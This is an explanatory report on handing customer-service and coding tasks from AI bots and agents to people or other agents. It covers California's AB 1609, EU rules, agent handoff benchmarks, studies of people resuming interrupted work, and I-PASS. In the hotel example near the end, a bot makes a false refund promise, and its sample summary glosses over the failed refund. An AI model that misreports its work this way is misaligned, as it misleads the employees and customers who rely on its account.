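Once the customer has reached an employee, the law also requires the business to try to keep each later hold or wait to 15 minutes, and the total, including queues for further escalation, to one hour. The 15-minute deadline does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business does not have to add a channel that it does not offer on 1 January 2027, but if it sells online and has a customer-service phone number, it must post the number clearly on its website.

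Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The text does not make clear what counts as one violation. For a business with annual revenue of $500 million, a single $10,000 penalty is 0.002% of a year's revenue, but if each customer left waiting counted as a separate violation, penalties for 1,000 customers could reach almost $10 million. Under the law, "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance satisfy the duty of good faith.

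Several kinds of business and communication are exempt:

- telecommunications and water services that comply with specified state utility rules
- hospitals' communications about care, billing and administration
- consumer reporting agencies
- channels intended solely for a business's own employees or for dealings between organisations.

A business also commits no violation if an emergency, an outage or some other event beyond its control prevents it from complying.

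### The case for the law and the objections

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, argued that bots and long holds waste hours of people's time and leave problems with health care, travel and utilities unsolved. The Communications Workers of America, District 9, sponsored the bill. A coalition of unions added that companies use chatbots to replace qualified employees who can handle complicated cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that a chatbot saves the company money but leaves the customer frustrated and wastes their time. Under the cost rule for escalation, a company that ignores the customer's lost time brings in a person too late. A legal deadline is one way to make the company consider that time.

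The original proposal would have required a connection within five minutes, and Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called its time limits too rigid. Later versions, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), raised the limit to 15 minutes and dropped a required complaints process for customers who could not reach an employee. Without that process, and because customers cannot sue under the law, prosecutors will have to learn of violations in other ways.

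CalChamber (2026), the state chamber of commerce, still objected on behalf of a business coalition in June. It argued that fixed deadlines push employees to put speed before care and make it harder to prioritize emergencies and fraud. It also warned that businesses might have to keep enough staff for their busiest hours at all times. The appointment option answers much of the staffing objection, since a business can move demand from a busy hour to a quiet one. The objection about speed is stronger, because an employee who takes over an unfinished task needs time to read up on it.

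The legislature met some of the coalition's other requests. The final text determines residence by account address and lists outages and power shutoffs as excuses. It does not include the condition that a business must provide a person only if the chatbot "is unable to address the customer's concerns". The customer's request therefore starts the time limit even if the chatbot has not yet tried a fix that would work. The chatbot can still suggest the fix while the customer waits.

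CalChamber also asked whether any live employee would satisfy the deadline or only one qualified to solve the problem. The final definition covers anyone who provides customer service or support for the business and doesn't mention skill. A business could probably meet the deadline with a general employee who then had to transfer the customer, as long as the wait stayed within the one-hour limit. The customer might then have to explain the problem twice.

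BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, objected that the exemption for business customers depends on the channel they use. The law does not cover a corporate client's employee who uses a dedicated support line, but it may cover the same employee on a portal shared with consumers. BSA wanted the exemption to depend on whether the person was acting for a business. The legislature kept the channel test, so some software companies may set up separate support lines to be sure of the exemption.

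### The European duty

European Union law sets a broader duty without a deadline. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a trader selling at a distance must tell consumers how to contact it quickly and communicate with it efficiently. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German consumer federation's case against Amazon that the directive did not oblige a trader to set up a telephone line. A contact form, an instant chat or a callback could be enough if it allowed direct and efficient communication.

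Since May 2022, an amendment has required traders to give a phone number and an email address before the sale. It also extends the standard of quick and efficient contact to any other online channel they provide. The general duty does not explicitly require access to a human, so a consumer stuck with a bot would have to argue that the communication was not efficient. The rules for financial services sold at a distance are more explicit. Since June 2026, consumers using a provider's online tools have had a right to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

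Neither AB 1609 nor the general European duty specifies what the employee must know when the customer gets through. A hotel chain could meet California's deadline by connecting the customer in two minutes to someone who saw only a name. The hold limits give companies some reason to pass on more information, because an employee who puts the customer on hold to read the log uses up part of the 15 minutes. But the hold would count the same under the law whether the employee found the rejected refund or missed it.

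## The cost of reconstructing what has already happened

The cost rule for escalation assumed that an employee needs two minutes to reconstruct the context, or four if the bot has first made another failed attempt. Researchers have measured the effort this takes in detail for AI agents that take over from other agents. For people, the closest measurements come from students and programmers who returned to their own interrupted work.

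### The parts of context reconstruction

| Part | The hotel refund | Half-finished code |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Reading the chat and the payment system's replies | Reading the agent's commands and their output |
| Inspecting the present state | Looking up the customer's charges and refunds | Opening the changed files |
| Repeating checks | Confirming the customer's identity again | Running the tests again |
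| Inferring why something was done | Working out why the bot promised a refund in three days | Working out why the agent rewrote a function |
| Deciding what to trust | Treating the promise as false until a refund appears | Judging whether the agent's fix is sound |

One part can replace another to some extent. An employee who looks up the hotel customer's payments can see that $180 is still owed without reading the chat. But the three-day promise exists only in the chat, so the employee needs both.

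The less the person taking over trusts the earlier work, the more of it they will check. An employee who believes everything the bot wrote will close the case. If they believe none of it, they will start again, and the customer will have to repeat the explanation. Some checks are risky to repeat. A programmer can rerun a test with little risk, but an employee who files a refund again to see what happens could pay the customer twice.

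A hurried receiver might read only the end of the record. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut with six AI models on 300 coding tasks. The models had to find the code relevant to a problem that another agent had begun to investigate. In 217 of the tasks, the full record mentioned at least one relevant file but the most recent part mentioned none. All six models found the relevant lines more accurately with an organised account of the whole record than with an equally long extract from its end.

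Another 739 tasks tested whether the models could continue from what was already settled, for example by not repeating a change of address that the earlier agent had made. All six models scored highest on average when they had the full record. Even then, the best model, GPT-5.4, met every requirement in only 57.9% of the tasks.

### The Handoff Debt experiment

KC and Budathoki define handoff debt as the extra effort a successor needs because the handoff did not contain enough information. This is separate from the difficulty of the task. Two agents could leave identical files, yet one successor could continue immediately while the other had to work out what the changes were for.

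The experiment used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software with tests that determine whether a solution works. The tasks came from the difficulty levels between 15 minutes and four hours. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, started each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points:

- after its first change to the source code (75 points)
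- after the first test result that followed a change (75 points)
- after its first change following a failed test (31 points).

At each of these 181 points, the researchers froze the files and gave them to a successor along with the original task. They did this with four versions of the handoff, which they call views. One view contained only the files and the task. The other three added either the full trace of the predecessor's commands, results and messages, a free-prose summary, or structured notes with fixed fields. The researchers instructed every successor to check the earlier work before relying on it.

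The successor models were Qwen again, Gemma (31 billion parameters) and Devstral (24 billion). KC and Budathoki measured effort in events, counting each action by the agent and each result it received. The table gives the median number of events per takeover, with the share of tasks solved in brackets.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 (46.4%) | 49 (42.5%) | 175 (34.3%) |
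| Files and full trace | 41 (52.5%) | 21 (49.2%) | 73 (49.2%) |
| Files and summary | 53 (51.4%) | 33 (44.2%) | 123 (43.6%) |
| Files and structured notes | 55 (50.8%) | 39 (43.6%) | 125 (44.8%) |

The full trace cut the median number of events by 57–59%, and the two kinds of notes cut it by 20–46%. These reductions seem consistent across runs and predecessors. They persisted when the researchers repeated the takeovers three times at 40 of the points. In a larger test that also used Gemma and Devstral as predecessors, the full trace reduced the number of events in all nine pairings.

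With the trace, the median first prompt of a takeover was 87,000 characters long, against about 10,000 with notes and 7,200 with files alone. Even so, Qwen processed about half as much text over the whole takeover with the trace as with files alone. A model processes the accumulated conversation again at every step, so avoiding dozens of steps can save more text than a long first prompt adds. With notes, Qwen took more steps than with the trace but processed even less text in total. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

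### Why effort fell more reliably than success rose

With the full trace, all three successors solved more tasks. With notes, only Devstral's improvement was statistically significant.

Information about earlier work can save a successor some reading and testing in almost any task, but it helps solve the problem only if the predecessor learned something the successor would otherwise have missed. At the 110 points where the problem was still unsolved, successors given only the files solved 14–24% of the tasks, depending on the model. The best view for each model raised this to 24–28%. Most of these tasks were probably too hard for models of this size, however much they knew about the earlier attempt.

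At the 61 points where the predecessor had already solved the problem, Qwen kept the solution intact 89% of the time with files alone and Gemma 95%, which left little room for improvement. Devstral kept it intact 77% of the time with files alone and 98% with summaries. Overall, summaries gave Devstral a net gain of 17 successful takeovers, 13 of which came from leaving finished work alone. The equivalent in customer service is an employee who knows that a refund has gone through and so does not file another.

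Notes could also do harm. Gemma solved slightly fewer of the unsolved tasks with notes than with files alone, though the difference was only one or two tasks and may be due to chance. In one case involving the testing tool pytest, the structured notes left it unclear whether the predecessor's change had passed its tests. The successor given those notes failed, while those given the trace or the summary succeeded. In a case from the documentation tool Sphinx, however, only the structured notes led to a solution, because they identified the bug and the relevant test and recorded the predecessor's doubts about its own fix.

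### Why a failed test raises the cost

Takeovers with files alone required the most events when the predecessor had already responded to a failed test. Qwen's median was 122 events at that stage, compared with 101 after the first change and 93 after the first test result. The other two models also needed the most events at that stage.

By this stage the predecessor has edited the code, seen a test fail and edited it again. The files contain the latest version but not the error that prompted it. A successor without the record has to discover the failure again, and may undo the correction without knowing what it was for. With the full trace, Devstral's success rate at these points rose from 19% to 39%, and Qwen's from 35% to 48%.

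The difference between 122 events and about 100 probably overstates the effect of missing information. Only 31 of the 75 tasks reached this stage, and they may have been harder to begin with. Comparing the four views at the same point is more reliable because the task and files are identical.

The extra time needed to reconstruct context after a failed attempt affects whether the bot should escalate. If reconstruction took five times as long as the cost rule assumed, 10 minutes now and 20 after a failed attempt, the highest chance of failure at which the bot should still try would barely change, from 53% to 52%. But if it took two minutes now and 20 after a failed attempt, that limit would fall to 26%. It therefore makes sense for a bot to try more often if it leaves a clear account of its failed attempts.

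### The Handoff Tax experiment

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user changes models partway through a coding task in *The Handoff Tax*. They paired a cheap model with a stronger, more expensive one from the same family, either Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched models at seven points and in both directions, using all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 58,000 runs.

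The receiving model always got the files as the outgoing model had left them. It worked either from those files alone or with the full record, a summary by the outgoing model, or a summary it wrote itself after reading the record. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| What the receiving model got | Claude, cheap to strong | GPT, cheap to strong | Claude, strong to cheap | GPT, strong to cheap |
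|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by the receiving model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| No record | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| *No switch: cheap model alone* | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
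| *No switch: strong model alone* | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

The "handoff tax" is the loss of quality and money when a strong model continues a weak model's work. With the full record, the strong model made up less than half the difference between the two models working alone. For Claude, discarding the weak model's work and starting again with the strong one would have been better. It would have solved 79.2% of tasks at $0.90 per task, including the cost of the discarded work.

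Removing the record improved results when a strong model took over from a cheap one and worsened them when a cheap model took over from a strong one. This suggests that the cheap model's mistakes misled the strong model, while the strong model's reasoning helped the cheap one. With a long record, each of the strong model's later steps cost 2.2 times as much for Claude and 1.6 times as much for GPT as with a summary by the outgoing model. The extra cost for cheap models without a record came from taking 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as with such a summary, probably because they had to reconstruct what the strong model had found.

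In KC and Budathoki's experiment, by contrast, all the successors did better with the full trace than with files alone. Their models were of similar size, so none was taking over from a much weaker one. They also told successors to treat the trace as history and verify it, whereas Ganz and colleagues by default did not indicate that another model had done the earlier work. When Ganz and colleagues did tell Claude's strong model about the change, its success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%. The gap in ability therefore seems the more likely explanation for the different results, although neither experiment tested this directly.

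In Ganz and colleagues' comparison, who wrote the summary did not consistently affect how many tasks were solved. With Claude, the outgoing model's summaries led to more solved tasks than the receiving model's, by 2.2 percentage points when the strong model took over and 3.0 when the cheap one did. With GPT there was no clear difference. When a strong model took over, however, the outgoing model's summary was cheaper in both families, probably because the expensive model no longer had to read the whole record. A person taking over would save even more, since they would have to read everything before writing their own summary.

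Discarding the record would be a mistake when an employee takes over from a bot, even though the handoff may resemble one from a weak model to a strong one. In SWE-bench, the receiving model still has a complete description of the problem, whereas a customer's description may exist only in the chat. Starting again also leaves any promise to the customer in place, although it can undo changes to files.

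Ganz and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time. Given the full record, Claude's strong model closed 86% of the quality gap in these conversations. It handled the final stage, when the user had revealed every requirement, which may explain much of the improvement.

### Why the results may differ for people

The successors in both experiments were AI agents, which read long traces much faster than people do. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, and *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to show how far coding agents outpace their users. In the Handoff Debt experiment, the trace added about 80,000 characters to the first prompt. At six characters per word, including spaces, that is about 13,000 words, which would take a person almost an hour to read. Each of the two kinds of notes added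 fewer than 3,000 characters, or about two minutes of reading.

Agents needed the fewest events when they had the full trace, but for people it could easily be the slowest option. A person would skim or search the trace rather than read every line, which saves time but risks missing the line that matters. The number of events is also a poor guide to how long a person would take, because an agent can open ten files in seconds, while a person might spend several minutes on each. KC and Budathoki did not compare the views by elapsed time, so their percentages can't be converted into minutes of an employee's work.

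Resuming a task is harder than working on it without interruption, even for an agent that did the earlier work itself. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents that returned to an unfinished task after working on others in the same software project. Their completion rates were 6 to 15 percentage points lower than when they worked without interruption, and their costs were higher.

### People who resume their own work

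Psychologists measure the disruption from an interruption by the resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the person's first action in the original task. In Altmann and Trafton (2004), *Task Interruption*, 96 students planned where to send simulated tanks and how much fuel and ammunition each should carry. A computer repeatedly interrupted them with a 30-to-45-second task of classifying objects on a radar screen. Their first click afterwards took 3.8 seconds on average, double the usual 1.9 seconds between actions.

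The students had between two and eight seconds' warning of each interruption. Those who could still see the tank display during an eight-second warning resumed faster than those whose screen went blank, but seeing the display made no difference when the warning lasted two or four seconds. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people use the time to link what they are doing to something on the screen that will remind them of it later. The evidence is modest, since the effect across all four warning times fell just short of statistical significance.

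*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that people were slower to resume a task after longer or more demanding interruptions, for breaks of up to a minute. *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) found that people solving puzzles had more trouble recovering their goal if the visual reminders had changed during the break. This is a particular problem for someone who leaves an AI agent running, because the agent keeps changing the work while they are away.

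In real programming work, the delays are minutes rather than seconds. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2009) analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, counting work after any pause of at least 15 minutes as a new session. The programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions with edits, and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

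The programmers spent some of that time looking through the code. In the data with detailed navigation records, they visited an average of seven places before changing anything. They started editing without looking elsewhere in only 7.5% of sessions. When they continued with the piece of code they had last edited, they began editing within a minute 35% of the time.

These times are upper limits on how long it takes to resume a task, because it is impossible to tell from the recordings whether someone was trying to remember an old task, planning a new one, or debugging before making an edit. The recordings also date from 2005, long before coding agents.

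Reminders taken from a record of activity can help people finish interrupted work as well as speed it up. Parnin and DeLine (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. In a laboratory experiment, programmers then resumed interrupted tasks with notes alone or with one of two automatic displays of their earlier activity. Programmers with either display completed tasks at twice the rate of those with only notes.

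All these people had worked on the task themselves, so a reminder could help them recall something they already knew. Someone new to the task has no such memory of it, and even a supervisor may forget the instructions they gave. One developer told Long and colleagues that after concentrating on one coding agent, they couldn't remember, or even find, what they had asked another to do.

### People who take over from an AI system

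A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that timed people taking over a task an agent or bot had left unfinished, so the two and four minutes in the cost rule remain assumptions. A contact centre could measure its own figure by timing employees from when they open a transferred conversation to when they take the first correct step.

The closest experiment concerns finished work rather than tasks handed over partway through. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed office tasks such as screening job applications. With only the chat, the agent's steps and the results, participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). When they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps, they judged correctly in 15 of 23 (65%). They also answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly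 when the diagram was available, compared with 57% when it wasn't.

Most errors came from accepting results that looked complete. One participant saw three applications and three entries in the final spreadsheet and assumed the agent had done its job, but it had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe. Participants who checked only the results were right in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the results, were right in 17 of 23, although more careful people may have been more likely to make such comparisons.

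Every task in the experiment contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The results show how often people miss errors, but not how often they would reject good work. Wu and colleagues also timed only a related task that participants did afterwards, not the reviews themselves, so the time needed to gain the better understanding is unknown.

Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, plan a study closer to a real takeover. Participants will leave several small programming projects and return after a short break, and again the next day, to find that an agent has asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. However quickly they respond, they will count as having resumed correctly only if they state the original goal, explain what changed and give the agent a suitable next instruction.

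## What a handoff summary should contain

Service employees who take over from a bot want to know who the customer is, what the problem is about and what the bot has already tried. Because the customer is waiting, employees want to see all this at a glance.

### What service staff ask for

For their 2021 design, Poser and colleagues interviewed six people for an average of 42 minutes each. The interviewees wanted a short, standard layout, similar to a support ticket, with:

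- the reason for the request, such as a complaint or an order
- the customer's identity and the product or order concerned
- the solutions the bot had tried
- a short description of the conversation
- relevant database entries, such as known faults and past decisions
- a recommendation for what to do next.

No item came from more than three of the six people, so this is a pooled wish list and not a consensus.

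From the interviews and earlier research, Poser and colleagues derived five design principles. The bot should:

1. follow the whole conversation and its own progress, so that it can transfer the customer at a suitable moment
2. identify the type of request, then ask questions that suit it
3. admit when it does not understand, and let the customer ask for a person at any time
4. start the handoff itself when it reaches a set limit, such as three failed suggestions
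5. give the employee relevant information from the chat and from company databases in a clear layout.

Only the last principle directly concerns the summary, but the bot's questions determine what the summary can include. For example, a bot that never asks for a booking number can't pass one on.

The researchers then showed five other service workers a scripted complaint, together with the information an employee would receive. The workers found the layout useful, and most said the most important parts were the customer's identity, the product and the content of the request. One suggested that customers who ask for a person should first have to give some minimum information, such as a case number. That would improve the summary but make it harder to reach a person, unless the bot asked for the information once the customer was in the queue. Nobody in this test had to take over a conversation,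 so it didn't measure how well the layout works under time pressure.

In *Don't Throw It Over the Fence!*, Poser, Hackbarth and Bittner (2022) describe a later design, a working screen they built for the employee. They interviewed six people with experience of chat service and drew on theories of how much information people can process at once. Poser (2023), in *Hybrid Service Delivery*, lists the three resulting principles: show little at first and the rest on demand, highlight who is asking and what they want, and arrange the information so the employee can use it immediately. Next to the chat window, the screen had separate panels for the customer, the case and the product, each with a button for more details. A countdown warned the employee that a chat was coming.

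Ten people who handled service or technical requests at various organisations tried the screen. A simulated customer had a laptop that would not charge, and the participants had learned the solution beforehand. Five greeted the customer after 33 seconds on average, then asked a question or made a suggestion about 30 seconds later. The other five did both in a single message, sent after 86 seconds on average.

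These times are shorter than the two minutes allowed for context reconstruction in the cost rule for escalation. But eight of the ten participants repeated one or two questions the bot had already asked, so they had probably started before they fully understood the case. The screen hid the bot's earlier suggestions behind a button, and eight participants opened the details only after sending their first message. Nine said the suggestions should have been visible immediately, which the interviewees had also asked for. The first message therefore seems to depend heavily on what the employee sees first.

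Participants disagreed about whether they needed the chat log. Four wanted it to reassure themselves about the request, while another four relied on the summary or wanted the log only as an option. Six thought the task would have been harder without the screen, but the study had no comparison group, so Poser can't show that the screen works better than a plain transcript.

Neither design has a separate place for the bot's promises. An employee using either one would probably have to find the hotel bot's three-day promise in the chat log.

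A third prototype, for IT support, is designed to collect better information before the handoff. In *May the Guide Be With You* (2023), Poser, Hörhold and Bittner had the bot ask people a series of questions about what the employee taking over would need to know. In two rounds of tests, people gave detailed answers and felt that the bot helped them describe their problem.

### Whether employees read what they receive

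A complete account helps only if the employee reads it. For *Reconfiguring The Customer Service Domain*, Martijn, van Hooijdonk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 10 managers, 10 designers of chatbot dialogues and 8 service employees at Dutch organisations, mostly in late 2021. The designers had noticed that some employees, especially new ones, did not read the chats they received and repeated the bot's questions. The designers blamed high staff turnover and wanted employees to have training.

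Opinions on training varied. One employee had worked on a pilot for several weeks without knowing whether they were using the bot properly, while another had no training and did not miss it. A manager first considered training unnecessary but changed her mind during the interview.

An employee may have a good reason to skip the chat, since a 600-word conversation takes about two and a half minutes to read. Training could show employees where to look in the chat, but a short summary would also make them less tempted to skip reading.

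The employees asked for the bot to be connected to the company's customer data, but 10 of the 12 organisations had no such connection. Without it, a bot can pass on only what the customer has typed. Managers worried about fraud and European data protection law, and some organisations dealt with this by having customers log in first. Bots can now often look up orders and payments, but the privacy concern still applies to summaries. For example, a summary shouldn't include a card number that the employee can look up.

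### Four forms of transfer

A system can pass on the full transcript, only the most recent messages, a prose summary, or a form with fixed fields, and this choice determines what the employee in the hotel case would see.

| Form | What the employee would see |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | Everything the customer and the bot wrote. The rejected refund appears only if the transcript includes the payment system's replies, and the employee has to find it. |
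| Last messages | The promise that the money will arrive in three days, but probably not the rejection. |
| Free prose | Whatever the writer considered important. |
| Fixed fields | An entry for the refund's status, even if the writer did not consider it important. A fact without a field may be missing. |

Li and colleagues compared all four in their October 2026 benchmark, HSC-Bench, although the receivers were AI models. In one task, an earlier agent has changed the address on an order, and the receiver has to report on that order. GPT-5 did the earlier work. GPT-4.1, an older model, then wrote the prose and the fixed-field notes without seeing the correct answers.

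To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched the prose and the last messages in length to the fixed-field notes. The target length for GPT-4.1's notes was 1,600 to 1,800 characters (about 270 to 300 words), which a person could read in a little over a minute. The full record had no length limit.

The researchers tested free prose only with GPT-5.4. The table shows that model's results on the 739 tasks about continuing earlier work.

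| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Last messages | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Fixed fields | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full record | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct state, taken from the answer key | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The comparison was somewhat unfair to prose because the length limit cut off 284 of the 739 prose summaries. For tasks about half-finished files, GPT-4.1 also had a list of the fields the receiver would have to report, but only when it wrote the fixed-field notes. On the 429 tasks without either problem, fixed fields still scored an average of 3.0 percentage points higher than prose, compared with 5.4 points higher across all tasks.

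All six models met every requirement more often with fixed fields than with the last messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points. But when Li and colleagues' scoring also required the order's status to be correct in one particular field, five of the six models did worse with fixed fields. For four of those five, the difference could have been due to chance.

The fixed fields helped most with information that the last messages tended to leave out. In the coding tasks, they kept 93% of the relevant file names that the earlier agent had come across, compared with 13% for the last messages. With the fixed fields, the models also reported completed actions correctly more often (87% of cases, compared with 77%), but they reported running totals correctly less often (68%, compared with 75%).

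A clear record of a completed action did not always stop a model from repeating it. In 19 tasks, both the fixed fields and the last messages stated that the address change was complete. The six models repeated the change in 2 of 114 attempts with fixed fields and in none with the last messages. Two repeats are too few to show which form works better, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a summary alone to prevent a second refund. The payment system should also block duplicates.

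The largest gap in the table is between the full record and the correct state. The model often failed to work out the current state from the full record, so a summary will probably help most if it states the present situation instead of retelling the conversation. Real systems have no guaranteed source for the correct state, but for some facts a database is nearly as reliable. For example, the hotel's payment system can show whether a refund is pending, even if the bot got it wrong.

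Fixed fields with a link to the full record are probably better for people than the full record itself, because people read much more slowly than models. HSC-Bench did not test that combination or any human receivers.

KC and Budathoki found much less difference between prose and fixed fields, and both saved their coding agents effort. One possible reason is that the agents taking over could inspect the code and rerun the tests, whereas many tasks in HSC-Bench gave the receiver nothing to check besides the summary. If so, the form of the summary matters most for facts that the receiver can't look up elsewhere, such as a promise made in a chat.

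### The structured note from the Handoff Debt study

The note KC and Budathoki gave to coding agents has 14 fields. Software fills seven of them from the files and the log, and a language model writes the rest. The last column gives the mistake or wasted effort each field is likely to prevent.

| Field | Filled by | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code has changed | Software | Assuming that nobody has started |
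| Changed source files | Software | Searching the whole project for the changes |
| Other files found | Software | Mistaking a leftover test script for part of the solution |
| Test outcome since the last change | Software | Relying on a result from an older version |
| Last test command | Software | Guessing which tests the predecessor ran |
| Evidence from the last test | Software | Knowing that a test failed but not how |
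| State of the task, such as "unresolved" | Software | Redoing finished work or leaving unfinished work alone |
| Understanding of the problem | Model | Continuing with a misreading of the task without noticing it |
| Work completed | Model | Doing the same work again |
| Evidence observed | Model | Accepting a conclusion without knowing what supports it |
| Failures and errors | Model | Trying a failed approach again |
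| Remaining uncertainty | Model | Mistaking a guess for a fact |
| Notes on undoing changes | Model | Building on a change that the successor should reverse |
| Recommended next action | Model | Losing time over where to start |

Splitting the note between software and a model is useful outside programming too. Software can copy a test result or a refund's status without interpreting it, but a model is needed to assess what remains uncertain. If the note shows which parts the model wrote, the receiver knows to read those more carefully.

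KC and Budathoki tested the note only as a whole, so it isn't clear which fields are worth including. Fixed fields also can't cover everything a successor might need. In one task involving the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with the full trace solved the problem. This is a good reason to keep the trace available, even if most receivers never open it.

### I-PASS in hospitals

Hospitals have tested structured handoffs between people on a much larger scale. At the end of a shift, a doctor has to pass patients on to a colleague who may know little about them. I-PASS is a programme for these handoffs, and its name stands for five parts:

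- Illness severity: how seriously ill the patient is
- Patient summary: what has happened and what the plan is
- Action list: what the next doctor has to do
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: what might happen and how to respond
- Synthesis by receiver: the next doctor repeats the main points back.

The receiver is responsible for the last part, which is to ask questions and show that they have understood, as HealthDay's *Better Physician Communication at Shift Change Reduces Errors* explains. This lets the sender correct a misunderstanding before leaving.

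The main study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014), compared errors before and after nine hospitals introduced I-PASS for residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The setting was paediatric programmes in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013, according to MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*. Besides teaching the five parts of I-PASS, the hospitals trained residents in communication, prepared senior doctors to observe handoffs and ran a campaign to maintain the new habits.

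The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which a patient suffers avoidable harm, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* points out that the study did not randomly assign hospitals and had no comparison group over the same period, so other improvements at the hospitals may explain part of the fall.

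The effect of the five parts also cannot be separated from that of the training and observation. A company that borrowed only the headings would copy the easiest part of the programme, and the Dutch interviews suggest that many companies neglect the rest.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine measures of quality were still better after 18 months, but there was no statistically significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections. Those outcomes depend on much besides handoffs, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge summaries only by how complete they look.

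Doctors also tend to stop following the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Most of the early evidence concerns residents, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* calls for further study of the format's use by more experienced doctors and in other settings.

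### What changes when the sender is a machine

Compliance is a smaller problem for a bot, because software can block a transfer until every field is filled in, but the entries may still be wrong. A doctor who is unsure about a patient may hesitate or answer vaguely, which alerts the colleague. A language model can write a guess as fluently as a fact, so the summary needs a specific place to state what is uncertain.

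A bot often escalates because it has failed or reached the limit of its authority, whereas a shift handoff happens when the shift ends, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The person taking over from a bot therefore needs to know why the task was handed over and which attempts failed. I-PASS has no separate heading for either.

The hardest part is the receiver's duty to repeat the message back. An employee could repeat it to the bot, but a bot that had treated the rejected refund as complete would confirm the mistake. In customer service, the employee can instead repeat the message to the customer, who can confirm the two charges and add anything missing. But the customer doesn't know the refund was rejected, so the employee has to check its status in the payment system.

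In delegated work, the receiver could be asked to state the goal, the recent changes and the next step before the software returns control. This resembles the test of understanding that Hapuarachchi and Edwards plan for programmers. The check would catch a receiver who had not read the summary, but not one who had correctly understood a summary that was false. For a password prompt, it would not be worth the effort.

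Unlike a doctor at the end of a shift, an AI system has a complete log, so it can link each line of its summary to the message or tool result that supports it. The person taking over can then check any line they doubt in seconds, without reading the rest of the record.

### A summary for the hotel case

Suppose the hotel's software compares the bot's promise with the payment system's reply, notices the contradiction and transfers the chat while the customer is still connected. A poor summary might read:

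> The customer contacted us about a duplicate charge of $180 for a recent stay. I confirmed their identity, apologised and processed a refund. I told them the money would arrive in three days, and they thanked me. I am now transferring the conversation for any further assistance.

This summary reads well and is almost entirely true, but "processed a refund" describes what the bot tried to do and leaves out the result. The summary also repeats the promise without noting that it is false, and it gives no reason for the transfer. An employee who trusted it would probably close the case.

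A better summary needs just over 100 words:

| | |
|---|---|
| Next decision | How to return $180 to the customer, since the first refund failed. |
| Promises made | At 14:07 the bot told the customer that the money would arrive in three days. This is false, and the customer does not know. |
| Verified facts | The customer passed the identity check. The hotel charged $180 twice for one night. At 14:08 the payment system showed no refund completed or pending. |
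| Actions taken | At 14:06 the bot filed one refund of $180. The payment system rejected it. The bot did not try again. |
| Open questions | Why did the payment system reject the refund? Would a second attempt work? |

The decision comes first so that the employee knows what to look for in the rest. Illness severity has a similar role in I-PASS. The promise comes next because it affects the employee's first message, and most participants in the 2022 test wrote theirs before opening any details. The verified facts are enough to establish that the hotel still owes the money. The actions follow so that the employee doesn't assume the refund succeeded or file another without checking. The open questions are last because the employee can greet the customer and correct the promise before answering them.

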